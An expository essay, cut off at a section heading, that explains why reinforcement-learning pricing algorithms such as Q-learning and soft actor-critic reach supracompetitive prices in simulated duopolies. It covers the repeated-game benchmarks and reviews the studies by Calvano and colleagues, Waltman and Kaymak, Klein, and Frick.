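# Why learning algorithms charge collusive prices where repeated-game theory predicts competition

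## What repeated-game theory predicts and what learning algorithms do

Algorithmic collusion means prices above the competitive level that emerge when pricing programs adapt to one another, without any agreement between the firms that run them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to set the prices of roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. Some programs follow fixed rules. Others learn by trying out prices, recording what each one earned, and coming to favour those that earned most. When two learning programs compete in a simulated market, prices often settle well above the level that competition between two sellers should produce.

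Long before pricing algorithms existed, economists used the theory of repeated games, in which the same firms compete round after round, to explain how prices can stay high without an agreement. A firm that undercuts its rival gains customers today, but the rival can respond with low prices tomorrow, and that prospect may keep both firms' prices up. The theory requires that firms can react to past prices and give enough weight to future profit. Simple learning algorithms sometimes set high prices when they can do neither. Algorithms that can do both also set high prices, but usually with strategies that are not stable by the theory's standards. There are several explanations for this mismatch, and comparing them requires applying them to the same market.

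### A market with two sellers

Most of the simulations take place in one small market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the usual test bed. Two firms choose their prices at the same moment, sell at those prices for one period, and then choose again. Their products are close substitutes without being identical, and a customer can also buy neither. Demand follows the logit formula, which turns differences between quality and price into shares of customers:

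q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/μ) / [1 + exp((2 − p₁)/μ) + exp((2 − p₂)/μ)]

The number 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The parameter μ, here 1/4, measures how different customers find the two products. As μ approaches zero, the products become interchangeable, and the firm with the lower price takes nearly all the buyers. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1)·q₁ per period.

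A single round of this price setting is the stage game. Its competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price in that round. Setting the derivative of a firm's own profit to zero gives p = 1 + μ/(1 − q), where q is the firm's share of customers. The solution is about 1.473, at which each firm sells to 47 percent of customers and earns 0.2229. The other benchmark is the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. A single owner of both firms would account for the buyers that a cheaper product 1 draws away from product 2, so the condition becomes p = 1 + μ/(1 − 2q). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) derives this condition in full. The monopoly price is about 1.925, at which each product sells to 36 percent of customers and earns 0.3375, 51 percent more than at the Nash price. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive,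 whatever its cause.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, cut this market down to two permitted prices, the monopoly price ("high") and the Nash price ("low"). A firm's profit per period is then one of four numbers:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prices high | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Firm prices low | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more in that round by pricing low, whatever its rival does, but both firms earn less when both price low than when both price high. The sizes of the gains and losses also matter. A firm that undercuts alone captures 78 percent of customers, but its margin per sale falls by about half, so its profit rises by only 9 percent. Its rival keeps 13 percent of customers and loses almost two thirds of its profit.

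### When punishment deters undercutting

If the firms meet only once, both price low. If they meet repeatedly, they may be able to keep prices high through a trigger strategy, which the economist James Friedman analysed in 1971. Each firm prices high until someone undercuts, then prices low forever. Whether this deters undercutting depends on how much the firms value later profit. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. For a firm that can borrow and lend at an interest rate R per period, δ = 1/(1 + R).

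A firm that keeps its price high earns 0.3375 in every period, which is worth

0.3375·(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 0.3375/(1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every later period, which is worth

0.3679 + 0.2229·δ/(1 − δ).

Undercutting does not pay if the first sum is at least as large as the other. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (0.3679 − 0.3375)/(0.3679 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.21.

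The numerator is what the undercutter gains today. The denominator is the gap between the undercutter's profit and the profit during punishment. Economists call this ratio the critical discount factor for that punishment. Here it is only 0.21, which corresponds to an interest rate of more than 370 percent per period, whereas a firm that changes its prices every week or every day barely discounts the next period.

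Firms must be more patient for a milder punishment to deter undercutting. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a firm prices high if both firms chose the same price in the previous period and low if they chose different prices. After one undercut, both firms price low for a single period and then return to the high price. The undercutter gains 0.0304 in the period when it undercuts and loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146 in the next, so the rule deters undercutting only if δ is at least 0.0304/0.1146, or about 0.27.

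The critical discount factor also depends on which prices the firms may choose. In the two-price version, a firm that undercuts has to drop to 1.473. The usual simulations allow fifteen prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and the best reply to a rival at the monopoly price is then about 1.66, which earns roughly 0.41 for one period. Because undercutting is more profitable here, the critical discount factor for a permanent return to Nash prices rises to about 0.40, the figure that Calvano and colleagues give for their market. Their simulations mostly use δ = 0.95, well above both thresholds.

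Textbooks usually start from a simpler case, in which n firms sell identical goods at the same cost. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through it. At a shared high price the firms divide a total profit π, so each earns π/n per period. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market and earns π once. Competition then drives the price down to cost and profits to zero. Keeping the price high pays if (π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to

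δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms selling identical products can sustain the monopoly price only if their discount factor is at least 0.5, and three firms need at least 0.67. The threshold is lower in the duopoly with logit demand because its products differ, which makes undercutting less profitable. The most profitable undercut there raises a firm's profit for one period by only about a fifth, whereas undercutting a rival with an identical product doubles it.

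A threat has to be both severe and believable. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the punishment must cost the undercutter more than undercutting brings in, and carrying it out must be in the punishers' own interest when the time comes. Game theorists formalize the second condition as subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy is a best reply to the other's in every situation that could arise, including off-path situations, which never occur while both firms keep to their settled play. A permanent return to the Nash price easily meets this standard because no firm gains by changing its own price from there. Dilip Abreu later worked out harsher schemes, in which a new punishment targets any firm that fails to take part in the previous one.

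In this theory, it matters only whether the discount factor δ exceeds the critical value, not by how much. If the critical value is 0.40, collusion is no more stable at a δ of 0.95 than at 0.45. Bruttel, in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, points out that economists nevertheless use the critical discount factor to measure how fragile a cartel is, and presents experimental evidence supporting this informal practice. So patience may affect behaviour gradually, not only at the threshold.

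### What the folk theorem leaves open

Trigger strategies are one instance of a more general result, the folk theorem. If the players of a repeated game are patient enough and can observe one another's actions, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself can arise in equilibrium. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) cites the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986.

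The two-price market shows the range of outcomes this permits. A firm can guarantee itself 0.2229 by always pricing low, since the worst the rival can do is price low too. If both firms price high, each earns 0.3375, well above that floor. But the firms could also take turns undercutting each other. Each would then earn 0.3679 and 0.1180 in alternate periods, and the average of 0.2430 is also above the floor. If any deviation is punished by a permanent return to low prices, neither firm gains by deviating from this arrangement once δ reaches about 0.72. Firms need more patience for this than for steady high prices because the firm being undercut has to give up profit first and wait a period for its reward.

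The firms do not need long memories either. Calvano and colleagues cite versions of the theorem for players who recall only a limited stretch of the past, and even a strategy based only on the previous period can include a punishment. With two firms, two prices and one period of recall, each firm has sixteen strategies, which makes 256 pairs, and Den Boer and colleagues checked them all. For patient firms that rarely make random moves, they found three equilibria, all symmetric: both firms always price low, both follow the one-period form of the trigger strategy, or both follow win-stay, lose-shift.

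The folk theorem is limited mainly because the equilibrium in which both firms always price low exists at every discount factor. Patience adds equilibria with high prices but does not remove the competitive one. Ivaldi and colleagues note that the theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach, or whether it will coordinate on a collusive one at all. Pai and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms, noting that proving collusive strategies exist does not prove that a learning process will find them. Repeated-game theory is therefore compatible with both high and competitive prices among patient algorithms with memory, and it does little to explain why either occurs.

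Repeated-game theory's definite prediction is that only the stage-game Nash price can last when firms lack memory or patience. If neither firm can condition its price on the past, nothing a firm does today can change what its rival charges tomorrow. Each firm's best plan is then to choose its best reply in each round, and when both do so they charge the Nash price. If the firms remember everything but have a discount factor near zero, future punishment counts for almost nothing against a gain today. In the two-price market, this already rules out steady high prices at any δ below 0.21, because no punishment can push a firm below the 0.2229 that it can always secure for itself.

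"Last" here means that neither firm could do better with another strategy. The prediction applies to firms that find their best replies, and it is an open question whether a given learning algorithm finds them.

### How a Q-learning algorithm sets prices

The algorithm in most of these experiments is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 as a way to learn good decisions by trial and error. The program knows nothing about costs, demand or its rival's aims. It keeps a table of estimated values, the Q-values, with one entry for each price p in each state s. A state is whatever the program can observe before it chooses. After it has charged price p in state s, received profit π and arrived in a new state s′, it revises one entry:

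Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, p′)]

The maximum is over all prices p′ that the program could charge next, so the bracket is the profit just earned plus the program's current estimate of the discounted value of the best continuation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces. The update leaves all other entries in the table unchanged.

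For example, suppose a program without memory in the two-price market has α = 0.15, puts no weight on the future, and currently assigns the high price a value of 0.30. If it charges the high price while its rival charges the low one, it earns 0.1180, and its value for the high price falls to 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.1180 ≈ 0.273. The low price would have earned 0.2229 in that round, but the program's value for the low price does not change, because the program learns what a price earns only by charging it.

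For that reason the program has to explore, which means trying prices that do not currently look best. The most common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the program picks a random price with probability ε and otherwise picks the price with the highest Q-value in the current state. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as exp(−βt), where t counts the periods and β is 0.000004 in their main example. At that rate the program still picks its price at random two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

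A program's memory is what its state records, usually both firms' prices in the previous period. If each firm has fifteen possible prices, there are 225 states, and the program stores a Q-value for each price in each state, 3,375 in all. This table can represent a trigger strategy, in which the high price has the highest value after both firms priced high and the low price has the highest value in every other state. A memoryless program has only one state and one value per price, so it cannot punish a rival for cutting its price because it has no record of the cut.

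Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner in an unchanging environment eventually finds the best policy under fairly mild conditions. With two Q-learners, each one's environment changes because the other is also learning. No general theorem guarantees that the pair settles down, let alone in an equilibrium, so researchers have to run the programs and inspect the result. Calvano and colleagues stop a run once the preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, which takes between about 400,000 and several million periods.

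Two measures then summarise how far the outcome lies above competition. The profit gain Δ is the share of the distance from Nash profit to monopoly profit that the algorithms reach:

Δ = (average profit − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229)

The collusion index CI is the same share in prices:

CI = (average price − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473)

On both scales 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome, but in between, the same prices give different values. Profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly level, so algorithms that price somewhat below it still collect most of the monopoly profit. If both firms charge 1.775, for instance, CI is 0.67 and Δ is about 0.86. Calvano and colleagues report an average Δ of 0.85 in their main example. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports an average CI of 0.67 for a replication of the same market. These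 results appear to disagree, but they describe nearly the same prices.

The labels vary as well. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses Δ for the index in prices, while *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) computes a "collusion index" from profits. A list of fifteen prices also may not contain the exact Nash price. If both firms settle on the listed price just above it, Δ is already close to 0.12, so a value of that size can come from the spacing of the list alone and is not evidence of collusion.

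### High prices where the theory rules them out

*Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) provided the earliest prominent evidence against the negative prediction. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises, so firms raise the price by restricting output. In the paper's simulations, the price was 40 minus total output, and each unit cost 4 to make. Two firms in Nash equilibrium produce a combined 24 units and earn a combined profit of 288. A monopolist would produce 18 units and earn 324.

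Waltman and Kaymak compared three kinds of Q-learner. One had no memory. Another remembered the previous period's outputs but had a discount factor of zero. The remaining kind had the same memory and a discount factor of 0.9, and so was the only one for which punishment could matter. Each run lasted a million periods, during which exploration faded almost to nothing, and the results are averages over 100 runs. Converted into profit gains, the outcomes for a learning rate of 0.5 were:

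| Number of firms | No memory | Memory, δ = 0 | Memory, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The theory predicts values near zero in the first two columns, but they are about as high as those in the third, and with three or more firms the memoryless learners did best. Something other than the threat of retaliation therefore kept output down in this experiment. The effect depended on how quickly the programs learned. With a learning rate of 0.05, two memoryless firms reached a profit gain of only about 0.31.

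They also proved a theorem that shows how this can happen. It covers two memoryless firms that choose between the Nash output and one lower output. Unlike ε-greedy programs, these firms choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that falls over time, so the worse an action looks, the more rarely they try it. If the learning rate is high enough, the share of time in which both firms restrict output approaches one as exploration dies out. Evolutionary game theorists would call joint restriction the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning the only one that still occurs a positive share of the time when random moves have become extremely rare.

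Suppose each firm in the market above can produce either 12 units, the Nash output, or 10. Two firms at 12 earn 144 each, and two firms at 10 earn 160 each. If they differ, the firm at 10 earns 140 and the firm at 12 earns 168. The firms leave joint competition only if both happen to try 10 in the same period, because a firm that tries it alone earns only 140, which does not reinforce the choice. They can leave joint restriction when just one firm tries 12. Two simultaneous experiments can still be more likely than one, because the chance of exploring depends on the gap between Q-values. Under competition the gap is at most about 144 − 140 = 4 for each firm, so the chance that both experiment together is of the order of exp(−8/τ). Under joint restriction the gap is about 160 − 144 = 16, so the chance that one firm experiments is of the order of exp(−16/τ). When τ has fallen to 1, the joint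 experiment that can start restriction is roughly 3,000 times as likely as the single experiment that can end it.

The result depends on that form of exploration. When firms make random moves at a fixed rate, as they do under ε-greedy exploration with a constant ε, random moves by both firms in one period are rarer than a random move by just one. Waltman and Kaymak found in simulations that the firms then spend most of their time at the Nash output. The result also depends on the payoffs, because the argument requires the gain from joint restriction to exceed twice the loss of a firm that restricts alone. In the Cournot example, the gain is 16 and twice the loss is 8. In the two-price logit market, the gain is 0.1146 and twice the loss is 0.2098, so the argument does not carry over.

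Other experiments do find high prices without punishment, under different conditions. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), memoryless Q-learners that explore at a low, constant rate end up above the competitive price if they tend to change their prices at the same time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows how such prices can persist for long stretches before eventually falling. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) compares patient and short-sighted learners in a simulated trading game. The patient ones closed 86 percent of the gap between the Nash outcome and the cartel outcome, although the rival never reacted to a deviation and deviating was profitable. The short-sighted ones, which no threat of punishment can deter, traded even less than a cartel would.

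In their own pricing market, however, Calvano and colleagues got nearly competitive prices from programs without memory and from programs with low discount factors. The theory's prediction that collusion will not occur is therefore correct in some simulations and badly wrong in others, and an adequate explanation has to account for both.

### High prices without equilibrium

The folk theorem permits high prices only for programs with memory and a high discount factor, and these programs do charge them. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. But an equilibrium also requires the strategies to be best replies to each other, and the programs' strategies often are not.

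In their main example, about half of the runs ended with both programs playing a best reply on path, meaning in the situations that actually arose. The strategies very rarely formed a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires best replies in all 225 states. The paper calls this unsurprising, since a program that learns by trial and error is unlikely to learn the best reply in every rarely visited state, and estimates that the errors reduce profit by less than 2 percent on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a somewhat different training schedule and found mutual best replies far less often. They froze 1,024 trained pairs and computed each program's best possible strategy against its partner. In 1,023 of the pairs, at least one program could have earned more than it did.

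Learning programs often fail to reach an equilibrium even when there are only two prices, which suggests that the difficulty of learning about fifteen prices is not the whole explanation. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the two-price market, where the equilibria are known exactly, with δ = 0.95. Both programs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift in 41 percent of the runs and with the trigger strategy in 2.4 percent, and both of these outcomes are collusive equilibria. In another 3.6 percent, both programs always priced low. The remaining runs, about 53 percent, ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, though some of those pairs still produced high prices.

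### Two meanings of "collusion"

Researchers define collusion differently, and how one describes these results depends on the definition. Waltman and Kaymak call any behaviour that raises joint profit above the Nash level collusive. Bichler and colleagues also define algorithmic collusion by its outcome, as learning algorithms producing prices above the stage-game equilibrium without instructions to do so. Under these definitions, memoryless programs can collude.

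Calvano and colleagues reject the looser sense of "collusion". They follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who holds that collusion involves a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms an incentive to keep their prices above the competitive level. Pai and colleagues observe that the looser sense is common in machine learning, whereas economic theorists require the stricter one. The distinction doesn't depend on whether firms communicate, since economists have studied coordination without contact between firms for decades and call it "tacit" collusion.

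Prices alone don't show whether firms are following an unconditional rule or a trigger strategy. Two firms that charge the monopoly price in every period regardless of what happens have the same prices and profits as two that charge it under a trigger strategy, as long as nobody deviates. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls the unconditional rule "naive collusion" and proves that it cannot be a subgame perfect equilibrium unless the price is already a Nash price of the stage game, since a firm could otherwise undercut a naive colluder forever at no risk. A trigger strategy can be an equilibrium because it punishes a firm that undercuts.

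Competition authorities have reason to care whether high prices are sustained by incentives or result from a failure to optimise. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon abandon programs that badly fail to maximise profit, so high prices caused by such failure would be of little concern to an authority. High prices that persist because undercutting is unprofitable would be a more serious concern. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) constructs a market in which two short-sighted firms repeatedly arrive at collusive prices although they have no means of colluding. It concludes that coordinated price increases among algorithms do not prove collusion without inside information about how the algorithms work. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by contrast, suggests widening the definition of collusion to cover strategies that contain no explicit threat. It is clearest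 to call all prices above the Nash price supracompetitive and to ask separately whether incentives sustain them.

### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for the high prices. Calvano and colleagues argue that programs with memory learn to punish price cuts, so that incentives sustain high prices much as the theory describes. *Learning to Charge More* and other works attribute the prices to incomplete learning, in which the programs stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) attributes them to a statistical link between the two programs' errors: when both are slow to learn the value of the competitive price, pricing high together looks more attractive than it should. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) and *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*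 (2026), among others, treat learning as a process that selects among the many equilibria the folk theorem allows, some of them collusive. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* start from the firm's decision to adopt a pricing algorithm, which commits the firm to a rule for a while. A rival can then optimise against that rule, and often does so by setting a high price.

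## The view that algorithms learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues argue that the programs in their simulations learn on their own to punish price cuts, as in the folk theorem. In this view, each program keeps its price high because a cut would trigger a period of low prices that loses more profit than the cut gains. If the argument is right, the ordinary account of tacit collusion already explains high prices among patient programs with memory, and only the remaining cases need a new theory.

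### How trial and error can produce a threat

A Q-learner's Q-values can reflect a punishment even though the program has no concept of one. One example is the two-price market with δ = 0.95 and a rival that follows win-stay, lose-shift. After a period in which both firms priced high, a program that keeps pricing high earns 0.3375 per period forever, which is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. If it prices low instead, it earns 0.3679 now, but the two prices differ, so the rival prices low in the next period. The program's best response is to price low too for that period, earning 0.2229, and then return to the high price. This is worth 0.2229 + 0.95 × 6.75 ≈ 6.635 from that period on, so the Q-value of the cut is 0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.635 ≈ 6.67. A program that has estimated both values accurately will keep its price high, although the low price earns more in the current period.

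The two values differ by only about 1 percent, and the program has to estimate that difference while its rival is still learning. A rival that prices mostly at random does not react to a price cut, so the programs can learn that cuts bring retaliation only once exploration has faded. But they also need exploration to learn what follows a cut.

### The main experiment

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs learn to punish price cuts in the logit market with fifteen prices. The programs had one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 speeds at which exploration fades. Random exploration visits each entry of the table about four times when it fades fastest and about 450 times when it fades slowest. Nearly every session met the stopping rule. At the midpoint of the grid,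 this took 850,000 periods on average.

The profit gain of 70 to 90 percent held everywhere on this grid, so it does not depend on one particular choice of parameters. The prices the firms settled on varied considerably. In the setting the paper examines most closely, with about twenty random visits per entry, the two firms charged the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions and different constant prices in another 37 percent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two levels.

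To test whether these outcomes were equilibria, the researchers held one program's final strategy fixed and calculated the true Q-value of every price the other could charge. These values solve a system of linear equations, and the solution gives the best reply. In about half of the sessions, the programs played best replies on the path of play. Across all sessions, the average loss from failing to do so was only 0.2 percent of discounted profit, and it was no higher than 1.2 percent anywhere on the grid. Many of the errors occurred because the ideal price lay between two listed prices and the program picked the wrong one.

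The loss of only 0.2 percent means that most rivals were not pricing high unconditionally, and that something in their strategies made persistent undercutting unattractive. If a rival charged 1.78 whatever happened, a program that also charged 1.78 would earn about 0.322, when it could earn about 0.353 by undercutting in every period. It would then forgo about 9 percent of its attainable profit, far more than the loss in the experiment.

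### A forced price cut, period by period

The impulse-response test shows what that something looks like. Consider a pair that has settled at 1.78, the most common shared price.

In period 0, both programs charge 1.78 and earn about 0.32 each. In period 1, the experimenter overrides one program and makes it charge the price that is most profitable for a single round, about 1.6. Its profit rises to roughly 0.35. The rival, which sets its price at the same time, still charges 1.78. In period 2, both programs set their own prices again. The rival cuts its price by about 13 percent, to around 1.54. The program that made the first cut could return to 1.78, but it also prices low, on average just above its rival. It earns about 0.25, so it loses more than twice as much in that period as it gained from the cut. From period 3 onwards, both prices climb, and most pairs return to their original prices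 after five to seven periods.

Over the whole episode, the forced cut reduces the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent. At δ = 0.95, a constant stream of profit is worth twenty times one period's profit, so the loss equals 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit. Across all sessions, the cut is unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

Calvano and colleagues describe the programs' response to a price cut as a finite punishment followed by a return to cooperation. They never observed a trigger strategy, in which punishment is permanent, and they think exploration explains why. One program would eventually try a low price at random, and a pair using that strategy would then be stuck at low prices. Pairs that can restart cooperation would return to high prices. The observed pattern is closer to Abreu's schemes, in which a short, harsh punishment precedes a return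 to high prices, but the programs' prices stay above the Nash price throughout and recover gradually.

The responses to small price cuts suggest that the programs have learned to punish, rather than simply forming a stable system that drifts back to its resting point after any disturbance. In the paper, when one program drops its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs charge about 1.55 in the next period. If they were merely drifting back, their prices would move up from 1.74. The program that made the cut would also have little reason to price so low in period 2, when its rival's last price was still high, unless its Q-values already reflected the rival's coming response.

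However, the size of the punishment barely depends on the size of the price cut that triggers it. From a settled price of 1.78, the rival cuts its price by about 13 percent whether the other program cut to 1.74 or to 1.43. The rival's next price also varies little with the settled price, averaging between roughly 1.51 and 1.59 for settled prices between 1.66 and 1.89. So these strategies resemble charging one high price in the settled state and a middling price almost everywhere else. That is enough to deter a cut, as in a trigger strategy. But it weakens another piece of the paper's evidence, a correlation of 0.76 across settings between the profit gain and the size of the rival's percentage cut. If prices fall to about the same level from any starting point, the percentage cut is automatically larger where the settled price was higher. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and dispute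 that the impulse response identifies a punishment mechanism at all.

The researchers also mapped whole strategies by linking each of the 225 states to the state that follows it. In 92 percent of sessions, every state eventually leads back to the settled prices. In the session the paper shows, the return takes six steps on average and eighteen at most, and prices fall towards low levels before they rise. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* maps programs with four prices in the same way. Most of its maps contain a central low-price state that play passes through after a deviation, but the maps for one version of the algorithm do not.

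Punishments were weak in one variation of the market, where another firm entered and left at random. Forced price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases, and fewer than a tenth of sessions ended in mutual best replies. The profit gain fell to just under 60 percent. The punishment view predicts a fall, but a gain that large with so little deterrence suggests that punishment is not the only thing keeping prices up.

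### Genuine and spurious collusion

In 2022 the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes reported that Q-learners settled on prices far above cost even when they had no memory or put no weight on the future. In response, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) called collusion genuine if the programs avoid cutting prices because their rivals would retaliate, and spurious if they are merely missing an opportunity to earn more.

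The paper separates the cases by removing the algorithms' memory or their patience, because punishment cannot work without both. If prices stay high anyway, the collusion is spurious. When the algorithms have both, the impulse-response test shows whether they punish a price cut.

Calvano and colleagues applied these tests to two firms with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who pay at most 2. They compared ε-greedy exploration that fades over time, as in their earlier experiment, with optimistic initialization, the method of exploring that Asker and his co-authors had used. With optimistic initialization, the program starts with Q-values far above anything it could earn and always picks the price with the highest value, never a random one. Each price it tries earns less than its Q-value implies, so that value falls and the program moves on to another price. This continues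 until the values match actual profits.

Without memory, the randomly exploring programs almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest listed price above cost, and never more than one step higher. The optimistic programs ended well above cost. The same was true when the programs had memory but a discount factor near zero. As the discount factor rose, the randomly exploring programs raised their prices until they earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and they then punished forced price cuts. Optimistic programs with no memory or a discount factor near zero did not punish forced cuts. The paper concludes that spurious collusion seems to come from optimistic initialization, and that programs can avoid it by exploring at random or by counterfactual updating, which revises the values of all prices in every period.

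The test without memory does not isolate the effect of punishment, because removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. The program then visits each entry 225 times as often under the same exploration schedule. It may price competitively because it cannot retaliate, or because it has learned far more accurately what each price earns. Lowering the discount factor is a better comparison because it leaves the table unchanged, though it also alters how quickly new profits displace old estimates.

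Optimistic initialization may not be the only source of spurious collusion, since Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless firms restricted output without it. Calvano and colleagues suggest that exploration in that experiment faded too quickly for the firms to learn properly. But in Waltman and Kaymak's theorem, joint restriction of output follows from how the chance of exploring depends on the Q-values, and exploration does not have to fade quickly.

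In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that their programs colluded almost perfectly when started with high Q-values and no random exploration. By the later paper's standard, that profit gain is not evidence of punishment unless an impulse-response test confirms it.

### Firms that take turns

Competing sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, as in Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 1988 model. Each price stays in force for two periods. The firms sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and all customers buy from the cheaper firm. Total demand is 1 − p, where p is the lower price. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 0.5, they share the market and earn 0.125 each.

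The programs choose among seven prices from 0 to 1 and observe only the rival's current price. This is enough for them to retaliate, because a price cut is still in force when the rival next chooses. A firm that drops from 1/2 to 1/3 earns 0.222 for one period, a gain of 0.097. If the rival then undercuts it, the firm sells nothing in the following period and loses the 0.125 it would have earned at 1/2.

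In 667 of 1,000 runs, each lasting 500,000 periods, the programs reached a Nash equilibrium with a fixed price above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of those, the price was the monopoly price. Klein then forced one firm in each of the 241 pairs to cut its price. The two firms undercut each other for a few periods and then returned to the monopoly price, and the firm that had cut first lost money overall. In every run the price jumped back up in one step, but the average across runs rises gradually because the jumps came at different times.

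When the programs could choose among 25 prices, however, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Prices moved in Edgeworth cycles, in which the firms undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumps back to a high price. In Maskin and Tirole's theory, the firms randomise over who makes that costly jump. Q-learners settle on one price per state and cannot randomise, so the same program raised its price every time. That program could have earned more by playing differently. The other was playing a best reply and earned about as much as under full collusion, or more. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark. Mutual deterrence therefore explains many of the high prices on the coarse list, but high prices on the fine list are partly due to one program's failure to optimise.

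### Neural networks and the speed of learning

Q-learning may be too slow to matter in practice. If firms reprice every hour, a million periods take 114 years. Shorter periods help only up to a point, because customers need time to respond before a program can measure what a price earns. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tests whether soft actor-critic, a more modern algorithm, learns to punish price cuts sooner in the same logit market.

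Soft actor-critic replaces the table of Q-values with two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. The "critic" estimates the value of any price after any pair of past prices. The "actor" turns past prices into a probability distribution from which the program draws its next price. This program learns faster than Q-learning for several reasons. Adjusting a network's estimate for one price also changes its estimates for neighbouring prices, whereas Q-learning treats prices as unrelated labels, so learning about 1.70 doesn't change its estimate for 1.74. The program can also choose any price in a continuous range. Each update uses a batch of 128 stored experiences, not just the latest one. Finally, the program must keep a certain amount of randomness overall, but it can learn to be predictable where one price is clearly best and to experiment where its estimates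 are poor.

The program also maximises average profit per period, without a discount factor. A discount factor that suits the algorithm makes little economic sense when periods are short. With δ = 0.99 per half hour, for example, profit a year away would have a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷.

Frick ran 100 pairs for 50,000 periods each, about six years of hourly prices. Profits first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. The runs had a fixed length, so the programs did not have to pass a stability test like the one for Q-learners. Afterwards, Frick switched off learning and randomness and forced each program in turn to make the most profitable one-period cut. In 36 percent of cases, the cut was unprofitable because the rival set a low price for one period, after which both programs raised their prices in small steps, matching each other. Most of these cuts were still unprofitable when the program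 repeated them for five periods.

This shows that retaliation can emerge within a twentieth of the time that Q-learning needs, but it is weaker evidence about how common retaliation is. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price, 41 percent of cuts were unprofitable. A cut from near the Nash price gains almost nothing, so it can be unprofitable even without a threat of punishment. Frick also notes that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but those figures are averages over 100 periods. The mean profit gain was about 30 percent, which corresponds to both firms charging about 1.56. The best cut from that price raises profit by only about 1 percent for one period even if the rival never reacts, which averages to 0.01 percent over 100 periods. Gains as small as those Frick reports can therefore occur without any punishment.

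The faster programs also earned lower profits. Q-learners in this market reach a profit gain of about 85 percent, and firms choosing prices at random would reach about 40 percent. The objection that learning is too slow is now much less convincing, because six years, unlike a century, is within the life of a business. But in that time the faster programs learn a weaker and less reliable form of collusion.

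### What other deep-learning programs learn

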